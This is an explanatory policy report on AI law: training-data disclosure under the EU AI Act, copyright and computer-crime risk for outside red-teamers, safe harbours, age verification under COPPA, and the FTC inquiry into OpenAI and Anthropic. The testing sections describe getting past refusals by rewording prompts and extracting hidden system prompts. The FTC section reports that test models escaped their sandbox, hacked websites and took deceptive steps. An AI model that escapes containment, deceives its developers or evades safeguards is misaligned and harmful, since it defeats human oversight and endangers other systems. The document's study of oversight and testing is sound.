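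Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models got extra questions about their duties to manage serious risks. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

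The deadline led to more summaries, but not much better ones. AIAL had found 39 by early August and 80 by December, including some from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, which had published none as of August. The lab believes another 46 models should have a summary but don't, although it calls that analysis preliminary. In August, the average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab assigned these grades using its own method, described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). It also found in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, a finding that doesn't depend on the grading method.

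A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for hiding a dataset. To outweigh the $90 million expected cost of naming the dataset in the earlier example, the company would have to think it had at least a one in four chance of the maximum fine. The chance is probably lower for a first offence. An order to fill in the form properly would be more effective, because the company could not simply pay and keep the dataset hidden.

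### The case for disclosure

Copyright owners, however, argue that if a company hides its sources because it would lose in court, the secrecy protects infringement and lawmakers have no reason to make it easier. The AI Act supports their view, since one purpose of the summary, under recital 107, is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticises the summary template for failing to serve that purpose.

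The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that copyright owners have to prove a company copied a particular work, and that the AI Office won't check individual works for them. The proof is in the company's files, which owners can usually see only after filing a lawsuit. Even then, getting it may take years, and an illustrator can't afford the long lawsuit that a newspaper can. The news publishers suing OpenAI accuse it of concealing tools that could have searched its data.

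As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would let copyright owners sue a developer for at least $1,000 per violation if it did not give them the required information about the use of their works. OpenAI's representative urged state lawmakers in December 2025 not to impose such a duty and pointed instead to the company's contracts with news organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). But other copyright owners cannot learn from a contract with the Associated Press whether their own works were used.

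Copyright owners have the better argument when a company knows its copying is illegal. Their argument is weaker where the law is unsettled. A developer may honestly believe that its copying is fair use, turn out to be right, and still spend years in court because it named its sources when its competitors didn't.

### Ways to get more disclosure

For safety, confidential disclosure is the most promising route, because most of the checks require access to the data and none requires publishing it. An auditor could give the company hashes of known abusive images, or the text of a thousand test questions, and receive only the number of matches. The AI Act already requires most providers to document where their data came from and how they selected it, and to give that documentation to the AI Office on request. Confidentiality would also keep the list of crawled sites from people who want to poison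 the data. It does less for copyright owners, who wouldn't see the results. It also doesn't entirely remove the deterrent, since a company that has already been sued may have to hand over the same documents.

Lawmakers could go further and limit liability in return for disclosure. For example, a statute could fix damages at the $750 minimum for each work that a developer had promptly listed. The highest possible award for 100,000 works would then fall from $15 billion to $75 million. But at that rate, the authors who settled with Anthropic would have received about $375 million instead of $1.5 billion. A limit that covered only lawfully obtained works would be fairer, since it would help a company with an honest argument about fair use without making piracy cheap.

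Licensing removes the copyright risk but not necessarily the secrecy, because developers and publishers often keep their terms confidential, which the EU template allows. Licensing works better for large collections with one owner, such as a newspaper's archive, than for millions of forum posts and personal websites. At the settlement's price of $3,000 each, half a million books would cost $1.5 billion, which a few companies can afford but most university laboratories can't.

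Openly licensed datasets allow the most thorough checks, because anyone can download them. The French company Pleias trains on such data, and AIAL gives its newest models an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. But the supply of openly licensed data is limited. Pleias's main collection has about two trillion tokens, while OpenAI reports more than ten trillion for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can disclose their sources at a larger scale, as the Swiss team behind Apertus did when it trained on about 15 trillion tokens and published the tools to reconstruct the data. That team had public money and no product to protect, so its approach suits research institutes better than OpenAI.

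## Copyright law and outside testers of AI models

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can still test the finished model. They might send a chatbot thousands of requests to see whether it treats ethnic groups differently, or whether it answers a dangerous question when they reword it. Providers generally forbid users from bypassing a model's refusals, and many researchers feared that doing so also broke US copyright law.

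### A rule written for films and software

Congress passed the anti-circumvention rule, section 1201, in 1998 to protect digital works from piracy. It forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Some of the software behind a chatbot is probably copyrighted. Researchers therefore worried that the chatbot's login page, limits on user requests and refusals might all count as such measures.

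Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a tester could be liable for bypassing an access control even without infringing any copyright. The control in that case was software that detected *World of Warcraft* players using bots and cut them off, which is not very different from software that detects suspicious accounts at an AI company.

A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each of 1,000 successful prompts as a separate act, a researcher could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

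The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners have to show that the section, and not some other obstacle, prevents a lawful use. The exemptions cover breaking a lock but not distributing tools for it, so even a successful petition might not protect a researcher who publishes testing software.

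### The 2024 petition

For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. His supporters included a group of academics, the Hacking Policy Council, and HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers. They wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including research on discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement in a model's outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of such research.

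Supporters argued that researchers were avoiding useful work because they feared lawsuits and losing their accounts. In August 2024, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the many signatures on an open letter about AI testing as evidence that these fears were deterring researchers.

The opponents were an app developers' association, two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. They argued that the proposal was far too broad because manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so an exemption for AI research might let people break the locks on films. They also complained that nobody had identified a lock that researchers needed to break. They saw the real obstacle as terms of service, which are contracts that the Copyright Office has no power to change.

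### Why the Register refused

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption because she thought the testing probably didn't break the rule.

She considered only generative AI that companies run on their own servers. Researchers can download an open model and test it without risking the loss of an account, and the supporters had not shown that section 1201 hampered that work. She then asked whether each safeguard "effectively controls access". Under the statute, a safeguard does so if users must normally supply information, or apply a process or treatment, to get in, as with a password.

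| Safeguard | What testers do | Why it probably does not break section 1201 |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's | A login is a real lock, but most district courts have held that using valid credentials does not circumvent it |
| Rate limit | Space out requests, or send them from different internet addresses | The limit makes users wait and does not ask for information; spacing out requests complies with it |
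| Refusals and filters | Reword requests | Countless ordinary prompts get through without any key, and the system processes a reworded prompt like any other |

Perlmutter also found little evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts to get round the chatbot's refusals. The artist Reid Southen lost his Midjourney account after reporting that the image generator reproduced copyrighted characters. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, although Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. Both cases showed that bans hinder research, but neither the team nor Southen had said that fear of section 1201 affected their work.

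She accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright. If it did raise a copyright claim, she thought all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers. But an exemption could do harm by implying that similar research without one was illegal. The Library of Congress issued its final rule on 28 October 2024, without the AI exemption.

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), which the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of prompts. Many chatbots have a system prompt, which contains hidden instructions from the provider, and some models have been trained not to reveal it. NTIA thought a researcher who got a model to reveal this text would be circumventing a technical lock.

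NTIA's example is the hardest for the Register's reasoning. A tester who gets a racist joke by rewording a question has not gained access to any obvious work of the provider's, but one who gets the system prompt can read text that the provider wrote and tried to hide, and that copyright may protect. Perlmutter replied only that this kind of prompting, as the supporters had described it, was unlikely to fall under the rule.

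### Why some testers welcomed the refusal

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group, called the outcome "a partial win" in the title of its article. Testers did not get an exemption, but they got a reasoned official opinion that they probably don't need one for the most common testing methods. Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, agrees in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling reduced the legal risk, so the company that asked for the exemption was fairly satisfied despite not getting it.

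The opinion leaves some legal uncertainty because courts do not have to follow it and Perlmutter repeatedly limited her conclusions to the evidence she had received. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption to study an AI system for bias probably remains illegal. Large companies still use section 1201 against people who access their services in unwelcome ways. In July 2026, a judge dismissed Google's claim against SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results, but left Google free to try again, as Techdirt reported.

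### The existing exemption for security research

A separate exemption lets people break locks on software for good-faith security research. The researcher must test a lawfully acquired device, or have permission from whoever owns or operates the computer. The purpose must be to find or fix a security flaw, and the researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm.

The exemption suits someone who buys a smart speaker and takes apart its software at home. It is of little use to someone testing ChatGPT, which runs on computers that OpenAI controls. That tester would need OpenAI's permission, and a tester who has permission hardly needs an exemption. It is also unclear whether bias counts as a security flaw. NTIA asked the Register to interpret the exemption to cover at least some AI research, arguing that a discriminatory output might itself be a vulnerability. She declined, partly because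 nobody had petitioned for that change and partly because the permission requirement would still exclude most testers.

The next Section 1201 exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the petition period closed in August 2026 and the first comments on ten proposed classes are due on 7 December. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which will get a fuller review, so the security research exemption should survive.

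*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) names several of the ten classes, including captioning, disc playback and video games, but none for AI testing. Unless one of the unnamed classes covers AI testing, testers will have to wait for the following round or persuade Congress to act. The article also quotes the Office as confirming that an exemption for text and data mining lets academics at nonprofit institutions break locks to compile training data for AI models. Those academics therefore have clearer permission to break the locks on books to train a model than to test someone else's model for bias.

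Petitioning again would take a lot of work. Weinberg (2026) estimates in *Unbalanced Interests* that dozens of organisations spent thousands of hours on the 2024 round asking permission for uses that copyright law already allowed. AI testers might do the same work and again be told that they don't need an exemption.

### Computer crime law and account bans

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Breaking a website's terms probably does not violate the Act by itself. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test the sites for discrimination, and a federal court held that breaching the sites' terms would not be a crime under the Act.

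Returning after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the computer-crime statute when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may therefore face a claim under that statute, even if they are safe under section 1201 by the Register's reasoning.

Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't bind private companies, which can sue if they have lost at least $5,000. It also defines security research in much the same way as the copyright exemption, so it may not cover tests for bias.

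Most testers face more risk from the provider than from the courts, because the provider can close their account. OpenAI's terms have long prohibited bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibits it without the company's prior authorisation. A provider's software often flags testers for the same reasons it flags attackers.

An early ban can make a test almost worthless. Suppose a model fails to refuse one reworded request in 1,000, at random. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is

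1 − 0.999^*n*.

A tester whose account lasts for 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding the fault, compared with about 95% for 3,000 attempts. A report based on only 50 attempts would probably describe the model as safe.

### Safe harbours for testers

In March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* ("red teaming" means testing a system by attacking it), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to protect researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting faults. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue these researchers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts. They wanted both because legal protection does "not prevent account suspensions". More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

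Many of the same researchers went further in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Software companies have had standard ways of receiving reports of security flaws for decades, but someone who found a bias or a dangerous answer in an AI model often had nowhere to report it. The paper proposed a standard report form, reporting programmes that cover more than security, and a central body to pass reports on to other companies, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on others.

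The companies have adopted parts of this. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 to testers who could find a general way past their protections against biological misuse. Participants in OpenAI's programme had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public might not learn about the faults they found. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue over it.

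The broadest promise is in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. In its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models agree to give enough independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for their tests or for publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data or endanger the public. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

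This comes close to the two promises Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it applies only to evaluators the company has accepted, and mainly to severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women still depends on the ordinary terms of service. Meta did not sign the code.

### Would a safe harbour shelter attackers?

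Providers can reply that an open safe harbour would also protect malicious users. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and a provider may be unable to tell the difference from the chats. The earlier figures apply to attackers too. Someone looking for help with a weapon has about a 5% chance of success if banned after 50 attempts and 95% if allowed 3,000. The Register of Copyrights had a similar worry about an exemption for testing on other people's servers. She mentioned the risk of abuse and the cost of running large numbers of requests, which might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

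Under the safe-harbour proposals, researchers would be protected only if they reported serious faults before publishing them, left other users' data alone and avoided spreading dangerous outputs. To protect researchers' accounts from suspension, a university or another trusted body could vouch for them before they start. Longpre and colleagues prefer this to selection by the company, which might favour testers unlikely to embarrass it. They also suggest letting suspended researchers appeal.

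These conditions work well for the promise not to sue. A court can examine afterwards whether somebody reported a fault or sold it, and a copyright claim is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. The conditions work less well for protecting accounts from bans, because a provider that waits to see whether a user files a report may already have given a criminal the answer. It therefore makes sense for providers to promise legal protection to everyone who follows the rules, but to exempt only vetted testers from automatic bans. Providers can keep their filters on for both groups, since a safe harbour does not require them to answer every prompt.

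### The UK's permission for testing models for abuse images

A provider's promise is not enough to protect someone who tests whether a model will produce indecent images of children. In the UK it is a crime to make such an image, even a realistic one generated by a computer. A tester who asks a model for one and gets it may therefore have committed an offence, even if the tester works for the developer. The law conflicts directly with safety practice here, because the most reliable test of the safeguard is illegal.

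As introduced in November 2025, a UK government amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers authorise particular bodies to test whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images. The government had in mind AI developers and child protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds these images online and gets them removed. The permission would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. The government promised to consult experts on preventing leaks of illegal material and protecting testers' wellbeing.

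This approach largely avoids the problem of malicious users, because an attacker cannot qualify just by claiming good intentions. But it exempts testers only from criminal law, so a charity with official permission would still need the provider's cooperation to test a closed model at length. The proposal also did not require developers to have their models tested. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing should be compulsory.

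A short list of authorised bodies suits tests involving abuse images, because few people should handle the results and a handful of specialists can do the work. It would suit research on bias much less well, because those tests produce little that is dangerous to possess and benefit from many testers who speak different languages and notice different faults.

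## Checking users' ages without collecting more data on children

The UK's permission for abuse-image testing concerns a few specialist organisations, but protecting children from harmful conversations with a chatbot can involve every user, because a provider can't find the children without checking the adults too. Under the main US law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA, 1998), a company may need a parent's consent before it collects the data that would show a user is a child. In February 2026 the FTC responded to this problem by promising not to enforce that part of the law against companies that meet certain conditions.

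### Consent before anyone knows the user's age

Under COPPA, a commercial online service must notify a parent and obtain "verifiable" consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026) describes how this duty depends on the type of service. A service aimed mainly at children must treat every user as a child. A general-audience service such as ChatGPT has the duty only once it has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. A "mixed audience" service, which appeals to children without mainly targeting them, may check a user's age first but may collect very little information until it has done so.

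Checking users' ages raised fewer privacy problems when it meant asking for a date of birth. A face scan or a passport photo reveals much more. Photographs have counted as personal information since 2013, and the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added biometric identifiers. If a mixed-audience service scans the face of a user who turns out to be 11, it has collected a child's data without parental consent. It could not have asked a parent first because it did not know the user was a child. The approved ways of getting consent are also intrusive. A parent may have to make a card payment, join a video call with trained staff, or let software match their face to their ID.

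The law is less clear for general-audience services. They scan a user's face before they know the user's age, so COPPA arguably does not apply yet. But if the scan indicates that the user is 11, the company has actual knowledge and must get parental consent or stop collecting the child's data. A competitor that never checks has no such duty, so the law deters companies from finding out how old their users are. Julie Dawson of Yoti, which sells age checks, calls this the "actual knowledge" paradox in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*.

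COPPA covers children under 13, while most chatbot protections cover everyone under 18. COPPA doesn't require a parent's consent to collect a 15-year-old's data, but a provider trying to identify 15-year-olds will also process data from some 11-year-olds, for whom the law generally does require consent.

The GDPR has no equivalent ban, but its data minimisation principle limits what a provider may collect. In 2025 the EDPB advised that a service usually needs to know only whether a user is above or below a certain age, which is a reason not to store a copy of a passport or even a date of birth. Software can estimate age from a selfie without identifying anyone, but matching the selfie to a passport photo identifies the user and so involves special category data, for which the company usually needs explicit consent.

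### Five ways to check an age

**Self-declaration** needs only a date of birth, which the user types in and can easily falsify. In a 2024 survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles had an adult age on at least one of them.

**Age prediction** compares a user's behaviour with that of people whose age the company knows. The software produces a score, and the company uses a threshold to decide whom to treat as a minor. Instagram's clues include birthday posts, friends and the times when a user is online, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026). Someone who is always offline during school hours is probably at school. The method requires a detailed record of what people do, though no documents. OpenAI's version mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to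 a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder.

**Face-based estimation** uses a live selfie or a short video. The software checks that a real person is in front of the camera, measures the face and estimates the person's age. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, reported an average error of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs, down from 4.3 years in 2014.

An average error of 3.1 years makes it hard to tell 17-year-olds from 21-year-olds. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years, which gives these results.

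| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 21-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 22% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

The stricter threshold keeps out nearly all the 17-year-olds, but most 21-year-olds then have to prove their age some other way, usually with a document.

**Identity documents** give an exact date of birth. The user photographs a passport or licence, and software reads the date and looks for signs of forgery. Often the user must also take a selfie, to check that the document is theirs. Errors occur when forged or borrowed documents pass or genuine ones fail, so the error rate depends on the checker and on how hard people try to cheat. OpenAI's help page doesn't list an error rate for the company that checks its users' documents.

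**Proofs of being over 18** let a website confirm that a user is an adult without receiving their name or birthday. A bank or government office that already knows the person's age signs a digital statement that they are over 18, and the person's phone stores it. When a website requests proof, the phone sends it and the website checks the signature. The European Commission published a design for an app that does this in July 2025. A zero-knowledge proof can stop the issuer and the website from comparing records to trace the user, because it shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid statement without revealing the statement itself.

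The age in such a proof is as accurate as the issuer's records, but the cryptography cannot detect a child who has borrowed a parent's unlocked phone. This method has a large advantage over the others because only adults have to prove their age, so the provider can treat everyone else as a minor without collecting more data on children. Adults who have no suitable phone or document, or who don't want to use them, are then treated as minors too.

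### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model uses the account's age, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI defaults to the version for minors, which it relaunched in August as ChatGPT for Teens.

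When the system misclassifies an adult as a minor, the adult gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. The account stays open, but ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and some other material. OpenAI lets adults keep using this teen version without appealing.

Persona, an identity-checking company, checks the ages of users who appeal. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Users may cover the ID number but not their name, photograph or date of birth. Persona deletes the images within seven days of the check. OpenAI never receives them, but it receives and stores a date of birth or an estimated age, then stops predicting that user's age. Where OpenAI offers the option, adults who object to having their behaviour analysed for this purpose can therefore stop it by submitting a selfie or ID. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection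 feature is misfiring* reported that many of the adults affected objected more to giving up further personal details than to the extra step.

As with the detection of violent users, even a small error rate affects many people. The Decoder's report put the number of under-18s who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. If the system misses 12% of them, 12 million minors get the adult version. If it also wrongly flags 5% of 1.1 billion adults, 55 million adults get the teen version, alongside 88 million minors. If one in ten of those adults appeals, Persona has to examine 5.5 million people.

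The 12% may be out of date, and a recent test suggests that new accounts do worse. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes the same work from inside the institute, which is part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT discussed being 13 with them, but the accounts stayed classified as adult.

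A week is a short test for a system that relies on account age and usage habits, and testers may not be online at the same hours as a 13-year-old. So the test can't measure the error rate for established accounts. The failure to act on a stated age is harder to excuse. If a user wrote "I'm 11", a regulator might also argue that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the user's age, even if no employee had read the chat.

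### A breach at Discord, and the risks to teenagers

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into a customer service system used by an outside contractor. The intruder may have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. The breach is good evidence for the privacy side, because even a company that relies on face scans or prediction ends up collecting documents when users appeal.

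As with chat logs, the longer a company keeps documents, the more an intruder can steal. If 10,000 people a day send a document and the company keeps each one for seven days, it holds about 70,000 at any time, as many as in the Discord breach. If it kept them for 30 days, as ABC News reports Meta does, it would hold 300,000. If it deleted each one within an hour, it would hold about 400. Persona's seven-day limit is much better than keeping documents indefinitely, but it still leaves many for an intruder to steal.

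The child-safety side has good evidence that many minors use chatbots and that some of the conversations are dangerous. The institute's survey found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. In its tests, a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl spent 15 minutes discussing cutting herself on an account linked to a parent, and the parent got no alert. Families have also sued OpenAI over suicides.

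It is less clear how much an age check would help. ChatGPT for Teens refused sexual roleplay in the tests. But among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% before the August launch to 23% after it, and referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%. The institute ran both rounds on teenagers' accounts, so the results measure the effect of the launch, not whether the teen version is safer for teenagers than the adult one. If the teen version handles a crisis badly, a more accurate age check will put more children into it without solving that problem. The institute, which AI companies partly fund, wants OpenAI to make ChatGPT adults-only until it does better, which would require even stricter age checks.

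*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts age verification among the ineffective remedies that lawmakers have copied from social media, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. The argument is strongest for protections that adults need too. For example, a provider can give a hotline number to everyone who mentions suicide without knowing their age. Under the GDPR's necessity test, this less intrusive option would count against an age check.

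It works less well when the provider wants to give adults something it withholds from minors. Altman says, for example, that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but should not help a teenager do so. He accepts that asking adults for ID is a "privacy compromise" but thinks it is worthwhile. OpenAI also planned an "adult mode" with erotic content but has postponed it indefinitely. The company therefore needs age checks partly because of what it chooses to offer adults.

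### What the FTC promised

The FTC said in a policy statement on 25 February 2026 that it will not bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services for collecting, using or disclosing personal information without a parent's consent to determine a user's age. The statement defines age verification broadly, so the policy covers estimating age from faces and inferring it from behaviour as well as checking documents. It does not cover services aimed primarily at children, because they have to treat all their users as children anyway.

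A company has to meet six conditions.

- **Purpose:** it uses the information only to determine age.
- **Sharing:** it passes the information only to contractors it has reasonably checked, which must promise in writing to protect it, use it for nothing else and delete it promptly.
- **Deletion:** it keeps the information no longer than the age check requires.
- **Notice:** its privacy policy tells parents and children clearly what it collects.
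- **Security:** it uses reasonable safeguards.
- **Accuracy:** it takes reasonable steps to determine that the method is likely to give reasonably accurate results.

The company must also comply with the rest of COPPA. If a check shows that a user is 11, the company needs a parent's consent to collect anything else from that child. The promise therefore removes the risk of running the check, but companies still have a reason to avoid learning that a user is a child.

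The conditions suit a selfie or passport photo better than age prediction. OpenAI collects chats mainly to answer them, so it can't delete them as soon as it has predicted the user's age. The most natural reading is that the promise covers the prediction, while COPPA's ordinary rules still govern the chats.

Nhando (2026), in *Unpacking The FTC's Double-Edged Age-Verification Gamble*, objects that nobody has defined "reasonable" and that a contractor's written assurance is not an audit. The Discord breach supports the second objection, since the weak point was a contractor's system. The FTC sets no maximum error rate, so a company whose system misses 12% of minors can't tell from the statement whether that is good enough. Nhando still thinks the FTC's approach may be better than letting companies rely on self-declaration.

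### What a promise not to enforce can settle

The FTC held a workshop on age verification on 28 January 2026. Four weeks later, it issued a statement saying it wouldn't bring COPPA cases against careful companies over age checks. The FTC is the agency most likely to bring such cases. By comparison, it opened its last full review of the COPPA rule in July 2019, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with the result.

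But the statement does not make the check lawful. It creates no rights, and the FTC can still investigate individual cases. The commissioners approved it 2-0, and a later commission could withdraw it just as easily. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties, so a new commission could in principle sue over checks that companies carried out while the policy was in effect. A court would probably sympathise with a company that had relied on the policy, but it would apply the statute, not the FTC's policy.

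State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA in federal court, and the FTC's promise does not bind them. Parents can't sue under COPPA, but in *Jones v. Google* (2023) the Ninth Circuit held that the Act does not block state-law claims about the same conduct. Some state laws go further than COPPA. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it scans anyone's facial geometry, and individuals can claim at least $1,000 if the company doesn't. A company could meet all six of the FTC's conditions and still lose a case in Illinois.

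A change to the COPPA rule would be more durable than the statement, since the FTC would have to publish a proposal and take comments before reversing it. The FTC said in February that it intended to start a review. Dinzeo (2026), in *US FTC getting closer to modifying COPPA rule*, reported in March that the agency was considering changes, but the FTC does not appear to have proposed any by early December. The statement lasts until the FTC withdraws it or publishes final amendments to the rule. Amending the rule would not change the Illinois statute or the GDPR.

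The states have shown how to fill some of the gaps. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 48 states that the design of Instagram and Facebook had harmed children's mental health. ABC News reports that Meta agreed to specific goals for the share of minors its systems mistake for adults, and to regular outside audits of its age checks. These terms bind only Meta, but they replace "reasonably accurate" with a number auditors can test.

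## The FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026 the FTC promised not to punish companies for checking their users' ages. By summer it was investigating whether AI companies had broken consumer law, and in October it demanded records of safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that looks hard for faults in its models has more of these records than one that doesn't, so consumer law may discourage safety testing.

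### From the incidents to the FTC's demands

Several of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were testing unreleased models. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that some models hacked websites and others took deceptive or aggressive steps. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

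In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, including some the public had not heard about. Many of these may turn out to be harmless. On 30 September, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating both companies and others in the industry. The inquiry was already under way by the time of the July disclosure, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The privacy group EPIC had asked the agency to act against OpenAI two years earlier (*In re OpenAI*, 2024).

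On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and lets the agency gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC could argue deception if what a company told customers in its marketing differed from what its incident files show it knew at the time. The agency is also interested in whether the companies took reasonable precautions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). That question would matter more for a claim of unfairness.

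OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. That day, Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors and warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. It also expected the government to keep scrutinising it disproportionately. According to Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*), the demand appears to confirm this. But the FTC said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, so the demand to Anthropic is weak evidence that the agency singled it out.

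The FTC does not appear to have filed a case against either company by early December.

### The states' lawsuits

On the day the FTC sent its demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their own consumer laws. The eight states filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

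Arkansas alleges in its complaint that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that the chatbot had encouraged suicide, fed delusions and helped people plan violence. The state also accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper age checks and keeping it too long.

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 users as one violation, the basic penalty would be $1 billion. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim; it must first obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it.

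The state also asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. This would prevent another escape during a test, but developers need tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. A narrower order that allowed tests in an environment the monitors had approved would protect the public without ending the safety work.

The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). To prove this, they will need OpenAI's test results. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July incident. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for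 teenagers.

### How a safety promise becomes a deception claim

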